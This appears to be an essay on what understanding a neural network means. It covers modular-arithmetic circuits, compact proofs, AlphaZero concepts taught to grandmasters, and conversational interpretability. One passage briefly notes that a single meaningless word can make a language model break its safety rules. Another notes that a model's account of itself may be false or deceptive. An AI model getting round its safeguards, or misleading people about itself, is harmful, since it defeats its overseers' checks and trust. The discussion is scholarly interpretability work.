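A network has no clock hand to turn, but it can represent an angle by two numbers, its cosine and its sine. For an input *a*, it looks up cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle between one number and the next (30° on the clock). It does the same for *b*. To represent the sum, it needs the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), which it can get from the four numbers it already has by using two identities from school trigonometry:

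cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then has to choose an answer. It gives every candidate *c* a score, using a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of *p*, which makes *c* the remainder we wanted.

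For 9 + 5 on the clock, cos 270° = 0, sin 270° = −1, cos 150° = −0.866 and sin 150° = 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The candidate 2 is also at 60°, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

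With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the runner-up would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using several circles, each with its own *frequency* *k*. On a circle with frequency *k*, the angle between one number and the next is *k* × 360°/113. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores from all of them. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, because eight steps make almost exactly one turn. But on the circle with frequency 35, it lands nearly opposite the right answer and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

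### Testing the account

This derivation shows that the method would work, but a trained network might use a different one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which gives a similar derivation, warns that a network "need not implement this formula literally". *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with cosine-shaped weights will almost certainly add correctly if it is wide enough, but the proof doesn't show whether training produces such weights.

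Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the formula inside their network. For each of the 12,769 pairs, the network produces 113 scores, more than 1.4 million in all. A sum of five cosines, with one adjustable number for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. The network has a hidden layer of 512 units between its input and its output. For 433 of these units, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity.

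The loan rule also fitted its network well, so a good fit is not enough. Nanda and colleagues went on to change the network. When they replaced the activity of the 433 units with the values their formulas gave, the network's accuracy stayed the same. Its *loss*, a measure of error that also penalises low-confidence answers, rose by only 3%. When they kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had apparently been noise. But when they removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that carried the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

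The account also helped Nanda and colleagues explain how the network had learned. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed poor for thousands of rounds of training and then rose sharply. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. They found that it had been building up the circles gradually since about round 1,400, although its accuracy on new pairs did not yet show this. The sudden improvement began around round 9,400, as training removed the answers the network had memorised.

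Other researchers accepted the account. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the method as "a completely understandable algorithm". *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes it as fully reverse-engineered, although several groups had revised the account by then.

### A second method: the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers with *p* = 59. One had ordinary *attention*, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. In the other, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to add perfectly. The first appeared to use the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The second used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

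In the Pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway from the centre to the rim. Seven o'clock is at 210°, and doubling that gives 420°, which is 2 o'clock again. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the rim at 1 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

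Unlike the Clock, this method fails on a single circle when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, 10 + 4 is also 2, but the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the face, which is on every line, so it doesn't single out 2. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by the absolute value of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). This factor is 1 for two equal numbers, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

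Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. When they kept only one of the circles in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for only 75%. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three. A person could have predicted every answer of both intact networks without suspecting that they worked differently. Networks varied in other ways too, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for having circles at all.

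### The layer that nobody had explained

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out a gap in both accounts. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had found that in the Pizza method this layer doubles an angle, but only by running it on every input. It is hard to see how the layer does this, because each unit only adds up its weighted inputs and replaces the total with zero if it is negative.

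Yip and colleagues found that the units in a Pizza network jointly estimate the area under a curve. Students learn to do this by filling the space under the curve with thin rectangles and adding up their areas, and each unit supplies one rectangle. For each frequency, the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where ReLU[*x*] is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise, and *φ* runs through a full turn. The right-hand side is the Clock score, apart from the ⅔. Each unit has its own value of *φ*, which shifts the cosine wave in its input weights. According to the formula, the wave in its output weights should be shifted by 2*φ*, and in the trained network it almost exactly was. The rectangles missed the true area by only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks. In 100 of them every unit had the same main frequency in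 its input and output, as this account requires, and another 27 came close.

The network was thought to use the Pizza method, but the Clock formula fitted its final scores better, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86%. The researchers traced this to a weak response in most units at twice their main frequency, which raises the score of the right answer where the Pizza method is weakest, for numbers that are nearly opposite. A researcher who had looked only at the final scores would have concluded that the network used the Clock.

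### One method or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which replaces a calculation with several smaller ones. To add 9 and 5 modulo 12, you can add them modulo 3 and modulo 4, which gives 2 both times. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2. A prime *p* can't be split up like this, but each circle still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in all the groups. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and they found this pattern in networks of several designs.

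Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that the two methods differ in practice. They re-examined a pair of networks published by Zhong and colleagues and found that the hidden layers of the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network receive the same flat disc of midpoints. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Across hundreds of trained networks, they found the two designs very similar in most respects, but the differences were statistically significant, and one of the measures Zhong and colleagues invented still separated the designs fairly well.

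The new evidence conflicts only with a more specific version of the original account, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. Nanda and colleagues had claimed that the attention and the hidden layer *together* produce the cosine and sine of the sum. In the Clock, the attention does the multiplying, so the sum is computed before the hidden layer. The circles, the handful of frequencies and the form of the final score are unchanged in every revision.

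In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim to fully explain an even simpler network, one without attention. They compare its units to voters whose individual biases mostly cancel out, and they can predict the bias that remains. With *p* = 23, the right answer to 9 + 5 is 14, but the network should also give raised scores to 18 (twice 9) and 10 (twice 5). These peaks should be only about half as high as the one at 14, so the network still chooses the right answer.

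He and colleagues can also answer the kind of what-if question that Grimm asks about the spilled coffee, in this case what would happen if the units worked differently. When they replaced the ReLU function in a trained network with |*x*| or *x*², the network still got every sum right, but with *x* or *x*³ its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. This happens because ReLU[*x*] equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and over many units the *x* parts cancel, so only the |*x*| parts matter.

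### Measuring an explanation by what it guarantees

Each revision seemed to fit the networks, so we need a way to judge how well an explanation fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fit *explanatory faithfulness*. Matching the outputs can't be enough, because ordinary arithmetic matches every output of a network that adds perfectly but doesn't describe the circles or anything else inside the network.

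*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes measuring an explanation by what it helps people prove. Suppose you want to show that no two even numbers below 1,000 add up to an odd number. You could try every pair, or point out that both numbers are multiples of 2, so their sum must be too. The second proof is much shorter because it uses the reason the claim is true. Similarly, a researcher can prove that a network is accurate by running it on every input, which takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network, or she can use an explanation of how the network works to shorten the proof.

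*Evaluating Explanations* describes how a researcher can turn her explanation into a program that uses the network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so the program must allow for anything the explanation gets wrong or leaves out. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee with a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee with a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found preliminary evidence that the more they understood about a network, the shorter they could make the proof.

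Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the hidden layer of their Pizza network. It has 512 units with 128 inputs each, and with *p* = 59 there are 3,481 pairs of numbers. Checking the layer on every pair takes roughly 512 × 128 × 3,481, or 228 million, steps. They aimed for a proof of closer to 512 × 128 + 3,481, or 69,000, steps. Using their account of the rectangles, they could guarantee that the estimated areas were off by no more than 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A guarantee of 100% would be worthless, so this is some improvement, but the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles. The method therefore gives a rough measure of how much even a very detailed explanation leaves out.

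A true explanation of a noisy network could still have a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that their main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. In a real network these errors may largely cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up.

A compact proof also doesn't show that anyone grasps the explanation, in Strevens's sense. It is evidence that the explanation is correct, but a computer can run the program without anyone following a single step.

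### When several explanations fit

The discussion so far has assumed that there is one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. The networks learned simple logical functions, and many candidates passed the tests that interpretability researchers normally use. More than one set of units could reproduce the same behaviour, and even a single set could have several interpretations. The same network could also match several algorithms, and an algorithm could match it in more than one place.

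For example, a network might compute whether exactly one of *A* and *B* is true. It might check whether at least one is true and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for *A* without *B*, check for *B* without *A*, and combine the results. Both accounts give the right output for all four possible inputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues found that even looking inside, by the field's usual standards, often doesn't identify a single account.

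Some of these explanations may be compatible. McCracken and colleagues' abstract method and the Pizza could both be true of one network, just as "she travelled to work" and "she took the bus" could both be true of one person. But if two explanations attribute the same output to different units, both can be true only if the network computes that output twice. Otherwise at least one is wrong, even though both passed the tests. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Strevens that understanding requires a correct explanation, because she might not be able to tell whether hers is correct.

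There may still be a fact about how such a network works. The Clock fitted everything researchers had measured in ordinary transformers until Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a new measurement that counted against it. Méloux and colleagues point to the idea of requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Compact proofs could be one of these, though two rival explanations might support equally good guarantees.

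### Four people and one network

Four hypothetical people each know something about a network that adds by the Pizza method. A student can recite the formula for the scores but can't follow it. A bookkeeper has never heard of the formula and predicts the network's answers by doing the sums herself. An animator has spent weeks with a moving picture of the circles and midpoints. She sees how the network gets from two numbers to an answer, but can't put it into words or symbols. A researcher can explain all of it, but only to other researchers. Does each of them understand why the network answers as it does?

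| | Lipton | Strevens | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | No | No | No |
| Bookkeeper | Hardly | No | No |
| Animator | Yes | Yes | No, or only slightly |
| Researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The student is the reverse of the woman in the planetarium, since she can state an explanation but lacks the knowledge that should come with it. She couldn't use the formula to work out which sums the network would get wrong with only one circle left, although it contains the answer. Khalifa might credit her with a little understanding, as he does other people who learn by rote, but that seems generous if the cosines mean nothing to her.

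The bookkeeper is the best predictor of the four, because she is right about every sum and needs no equipment. In the looser sense, the network is perfectly simulatable for her. But when she says that it answers 2 because 9 + 5 is 14 and 14 − 12 is 2, she explains why 2 is the right answer, but not why the network gives it. Lipton might credit her with some understanding, as he did Galileo's reader, since if she knows that the network never makes mistakes, she knows that its answer had to be 2. If someone removed all but one of the circles, she would still predict that the network gets every sum right, and most of her predictions would be wrong.

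With one circle left, the animator would do much better. She could point to pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle to indicate that the network will have trouble with them. Her colleagues could test her on circles she has never seen, just as the technician's colleagues could use new photographs. But here they also have a written account of the mechanism, so they could check whether she is right about each step, including the midpoint and the doubling of the angle, by asking her to choose between a correct picture and a false one.

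If the animator passed these tests, it would be hard to deny that she understands the network. Lipton would say that she understands it without an explanation, and Strevens would say that she has grasped the explanation Zhong and colleagues wrote down. Hills would have to say that she lacks one of the abilities necessary for understanding, or has it only to a low degree. If Hills's standard is applied strictly, the animator fails it just as the student does, who can only repeat the formula. This is a reason not to make the ability to explain a strict requirement. It is a weaker objection to Hills's account if understanding comes in degrees, because the animator has most of the other abilities and the student has almost none.

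The researcher meets all three standards, none of which requires an outsider to be able to follow her explanation. But her colleagues' agreement does not guarantee that she is right. Suppose that in 2023 she had given them a clear account of an ordinary transformer, saying that the attention does all the multiplying. They would probably have accepted it. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, she would have understood the circles and the final scores but been wrong about a step in between.

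Hills would also expect her to be able to handle similar cases, such as multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks that multiply modulo *p* seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that they only seemed to because the numbers were listed in the wrong order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so 4 is the second power and 3 is the third. To multiply 4 by 3, you add 2 and 3 to get the fifth power, which is 2 again because the powers repeat after four steps. If the numbers go around the circle in this order, multiplying is the same as turning, and the network's weights again show only a few frequencies. Someone who understood the addition network could follow this at once and might even have thought of it herself, while the student could only have learned it as another formula.

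## Learning a model's concepts without a stated explanation

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. They taught these ideas to four of the world's best chess players through examples alone, because nobody had a description of them.

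AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human concepts could be read from its network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't have.

### How the researchers found the concepts

AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves in a chess position are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. In the two layers where Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts, each list has 16,384 entries.

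The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with a worse one it had considered, and looked for weights that give the chosen continuation a higher score at every step. They reversed the comparison for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

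Suppose a layer has only three activations, with values of 3, 1 and 2 after AlphaZero's move and 1, 4 and 2 after the worse one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 3 and 1, so the better move scores higher. Weights of 2, 0 and 1 also work, giving scores of 8 and 4, as do many others. To narrow the choice, the researchers used several worse continuations that branch off at different points and kept the weights with the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero.

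Many of the concepts this produces are familiar or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. A concept that distinguishes them probably appeared late in training and is less likely to be elementary.

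They then tested whether a machine could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Requiring a student that hadn't already learned the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

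The last filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reconstructed the concept's weights better than the grandmasters' patterns did. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. But the comparison only covers what happens in games, and players may know ideas they rarely get to use.

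### Teaching four grandmasters

All four players had held a world championship title of some kind. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept, which gave them a starting score. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

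In one puzzle, White can move a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's move weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

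The scores, with the change in percentage points, were:

| Player | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 51 afterward. (Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16.) Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

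The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it is hard to treat it as more than that. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, about seven times the standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, and two concepts lost at least one each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them. Even if those gains were spread as evenly as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less decisive.

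A more serious weakness is that the study reports no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves, a player might just start to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. However, lessons on one concept also improved their machine student's play in random positions, which suggests that the worry is reasonable. Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could have tested one player on another's puzzles. If the player had improved just as much on those, the lessons would have taught something general rather than the particular concepts.

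The puzzles also varied in difficulty. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, describes a poor puzzle that the filters missed. It also describes "overthinking", where players mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose a different one. With four puzzles per concept, one such answer changes a score by 25 percentage points.

### Did the players understand chess or AlphaZero?

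The players could put some of what they learned into words. One said that a quiet queen move in another puzzle was useful because it stopped a knight from reaching e4, protected f4 and prepared a pawn advance. This is an ordinary explanation of a chess move, and it would satisfy Hills as well as Lipton and Strevens.

Nobody could clearly state what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. They admit that it may not be clear what unites the puzzles with the bishop and the queen. To learn more, they mapped how the concept relates to ones that already have names, and found that it was connected with how much space White controls and with recapturing pieces. These connections give only a rough idea of what the concept is.

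A player who recognises such a concept is more like Kuhn's physics student, who has no rule for the resemblance she sees, than like the woman watching the orrery. Like that student, the players already knew a lot of theory that they could state. The study is therefore some evidence that people can add tacit knowledge to what they can explain, but it doesn't show how far anyone could get with tacit knowledge alone.

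The players also probably learned little about AlphaZero itself. They never saw its activations, and they were scored on finding its moves, which are usually very good. A player who gets better at chess will match AlphaZero more often without thinking about the program, much as the bookkeeper predicted the adding network's output by doing the sums herself. The only difference is that the players couldn't find the moves at first and learned how from the program.

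To tell whether the players had learned about chess or about AlphaZero, the researchers could have used positions where AlphaZero goes wrong and checked whether the players found the better move or predicted AlphaZero's mistake. They could also have asked the players which of the two versions of AlphaZero would make each move. Until someone runs a test like this, the safest conclusion is that the players came to understand chess a little better. They may also have learned what kinds of plan AlphaZero favours, similar to what the nurse learned about the pneumonia model by moving sliders.

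### Prediction as a test of understanding

The last phase was in effect a test of simulatability, because the players' answers were right if they matched AlphaZero's moves. In the usual version of this test, researchers show people some of a model's inputs and outputs, with or without an explanation, and ask them to predict its output for new inputs. If the people who had the explanation do better, it probably taught them something about the model. In a harder version, researchers change one thing about an input and ask people how the output will change.

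Chromik's participants took a small test of this kind, and their low scores showed that they understood less than they thought. That is a good reason to use prediction tests, even if passing one doesn't prove understanding.

People can pass the test without understanding why the model does anything, as the bookkeeper would, and they can fail it even if they do understand. A player who sees exactly what AlphaZero's move would achieve, but decides that another move is safer, gets the puzzle wrong. A researcher who knows how a network works also fails the test if she can't do the network's arithmetic in her head.

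Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, accept that prediction is only a proxy for understanding. They think nobody can directly evaluate a person's mental picture of a machine, so researchers have to measure what she can do with it. Their proposed test covers the machine's concepts as well as its final outputs. A concept here is any property whose value the machine determines, such as whether it would refuse a request or rate an answer highly, or whether a particular unit in its network becomes active. A person learns about the concept and then classifies new cases. Her score is the share of cases where her answer matches the machine's.

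This test can reveal more than asking her to predict the output. Anyone who can add can predict what both the Clock and the Pizza networks will answer, but knowing how to add isn't enough to predict which units will respond to a given pair of numbers. The test also fits Strevens's recognition account of grasping. Schut and colleagues could have given their players a similar test, for instance by mixing up new puzzles from three concepts, asking the players to sort them into three piles, and using the weights to check the answers.

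The choice of cases matters as much here as it did for the loan rule. Kim and colleagues imagine a machine that rates flowery answers highly. Suppose a person learns to judge answers by style, but the machine is actually responding to length. In a sample of 100 answers, 45 are long and flowery, 45 are short and plain, five are long and plain, and five are short and flowery. If she sorts the answers by style, she gets 90 right but misses all ten mixed cases, which are the only ones that could have shown which property the machine was using.

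A person with a perfect score could recognise every position in which a chess concept is present, but she would have only part of an explanation, because she might still not know why AlphaZero acquired the concept or how its later layers use it.

For some concepts, researchers can't find out the right classification. In those cases, Kim and colleagues would measure performance at the task itself, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating goes up. This is a much weaker test of understanding, because the rating might rise for many reasons unrelated to the concept.

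### Learning about a model by talking to it

This test comes from *agentic interpretability*, a research programme in which a language model helps a person understand it through conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to fit. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a network's internals. In one of their imagined examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It then designs puzzles for that weakness and answers the player's questions.

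Schut and colleagues also wanted something more interactive. Their players saw the lines AlphaZero had calculated but couldn't try their own moves and see how it would reply. A player who could do this would learn why her own move fails as well as why AlphaZero's works, and could better answer questions about what would have happened after other moves.

But a model that can hold a conversation may be unable to explain how it works. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but can't teach someone the rules of their grammar. If the comparison is right, the model's knowledge may be tacit, and its account of itself may be false. A clear and friendly conversation could then give a person an illusion of explanatory depth. The classification test helps guard against this because it compares the person's answers with what the model does, not with how it describes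 itself.

Kim and colleagues admit that their approach is a poor choice for detecting deception, because it relies on the model's cooperation and may miss important behaviour. It is also difficult to evaluate. Each person's replies shape the conversation, so no two people receive quite the same explanation, and researchers may struggle to repeat a result. Replacing the human student with a second language model would be quicker and cheaper, but it would only show that a machine can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues' first filter has the same limitation. Their machine student learned every concept that reached the players, but the players' scores didn't improve for five of the 13 concepts.

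A conversation also leaves no diagram or formula for others to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for the person to check and correct. This would turn some of what she had learned into a stated explanation. For a concept like AlphaZero's, however, the summary might be as vague as Schut and colleagues' own labels.

### New words for machine concepts

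Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that such labels are vague because people don't have the right words. They start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that understanding a machine is a problem of communication. They propose inventing new words for human concepts that machines need to learn and machine concepts that people need to learn.

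Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on a language model. The model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it, so researchers can add a word by training a new list and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained one word for limits on the length of an answer and another for variety among answers, using examples of which answers were preferable. Putting these words in their requests let them control the length of the model's answers and get more varied ones. They also trained a word for the model's own notion of a good answer, to help people find out what that notion is.

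This training teaches the model to use the word. The person who types it learns nothing about the concept until she sees how the answers change, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They think a successful word must stand for something the learner can grasp, which is why they consider chess champions good students for AlphaZero's concepts.

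A new word can make tacit knowledge easier to test and pass on, even if the people who use it can't define it and can teach it only by pointing at examples. Suppose two players learn to recognise the same AlphaZero concept and agree to call it a "sidle". They can then argue about whether a position contains one, discover that they disagree about endgames, and check who is right. They can also ask what happens when both sides have a sidle available. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about "house", which combines with other words to form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

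A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is one they already have. Researchers at OpenAI found a network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name for what the unit responds to, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

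The new word is a problem for the view that whoever understands must be able to explain. On Tuesday, a player who says "White moved the queen because of the sidle" has explained the move in words, which she couldn't do on Monday, before she and her friend had the word. It would be odd if she understood the move only on Tuesday, since all she has gained is a name for something she could already recognise. Someone who picked up the word in conversation could say the same sentence without knowing what it means. Hills can reply that he doesn't understand the move because he couldn't apply the idea to similar positions, but then he differs from the player in that ability, not in the ability to produce the sentence.

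Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that we already have all the words we need, because "we can't understand what we can't describe". They concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in ordinary words, but think such descriptions would be too cumbersome to be useful, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This makes their conclusion more modest than their title, since a long description would still use our existing vocabulary. They also cite the chess study as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", but the players in that study learned without new words. New words may therefore help people share what they understand more than they help them understand it.

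### Concepts that no human could learn

Some concepts might be alien in a stronger sense, because no human could learn to recognise them or follow a description of them. Adding one apparently meaningless word to a request can make a language model break its safety rules, and nobody can see why that word works when another doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to reason about such cases. They also reject the idea that larger models will come to share our concepts, because a machine with abilities beyond any human's may depend on concepts that no human has.

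Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They don't claim to have proved it, but argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. They also hold that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts a person already has. A chess champion may therefore understand a concept that a beginner can't, and people who grow up with better words and examples may understand concepts that today's champions can't.

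A computer could identify an alien concept for us, but this might not help much. Suppose researchers find weights for a chess concept that no player can learn to see. A program that multiplies the network's activations by these weights and adds the results can always tell them correctly whether a position has the concept. But they are worse off than Strevens's child with the prime numbers. She can follow her whole calculation, while they can follow only the last step of theirs, because the activations come from many earlier layers that they don't understand.

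Strevens would say that if a move depends on such a concept, it has a correct explanation that no human can grasp, so no human fully understands why AlphaZero made it. People could at best grasp a shallow explanation, for example that the move disappears when someone switches off a certain group of units. Hills would agree, since people can't explain in their own words what they can't follow. Lipton's position is the most generous, because it would let a player gain some understanding through tacit knowledge of how the concept affects AlphaZero's moves, without having an explanation. But he still requires some knowledge, and we could have none if the concept were completely beyond us. Páez and Dellsén would allow some understanding through a simplified account, provided people knew roughly where it failed.

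It would be very hard to show that a concept is alien in this sense. The five concepts on which Schut and colleagues' players didn't improve might be beyond any human, but the players saw only four examples of each and had limited time. They might have done better with 40 examples, or by playing the positions out against AlphaZero. A defender of Explanatory Optimism can always blame the teaching when people fail to learn a concept, so the conjecture is much easier to support than to refute.

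## Whether results that only specialists can use count as understanding

A chess champion may understand one of AlphaZero's concepts that a beginner never will, and nobody would doubt the champion's understanding because the beginner lacks it. Much interpretability research is similar, in that only people with years of training can follow it. Someone who doubts that such work counts as understanding may be asking whether the specialist understands the model, whether her field or the public understands it because she does, or whether a layperson who accepts her report understands it.

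Suppose a researcher works out why a hospital's network labels certain mammograms as showing dense breast tissue. Five colleagues can follow her explanation. The radiologist who uses the network can't follow it, but he trusts her and repeats her conclusion to his patients. One could consistently hold that the researcher and her field understand the network but the radiologist doesn't.

### Interpretable to whom?

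Some researchers object to calling a model interpretable without saying who can interpret it. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, made this argument early on. They define interpretability as the degree to which a particular agent gains information about a system and can use it, so the same network may be highly interpretable to its developer and not at all to a patient. They describe six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. One of their examples is a lender that uses such a system to assess applicants:

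| Role | In the loan example | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The people who build the system | To improve it |
| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right information and pass on a useful answer |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the rules for lending | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To get a lower risk score, or to challenge the decision |
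| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants | To know how the system uses their data |
| Examiners | Regulators | To check the system |

Some of these people need different information, not just a simpler version of the same explanation. An earlier applicant might want to know what will happen if the lender deletes her data. A neural network's behaviour won't change until someone retrains it, but the deletion takes effect at once in a system that compares each new applicant with the most similar earlier ones. A new applicant has no use for this information. The interests of lenders and applicants can also conflict, since a lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will find ways to cheat it.

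Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think the best explanation of a network depends on what a person wants to do with it and on the concepts she already has. Someone who wants to steer a model's behaviour roughly may need much less detail than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". For the network that adds numbers, a curious reader may be satisfied to learn that it turns them into angles, but Yip and colleagues needed to know how its hidden units were spaced to prove a tight limit on its errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be faithful to the network, so a false explanation isn't correct just because it suits its audience.

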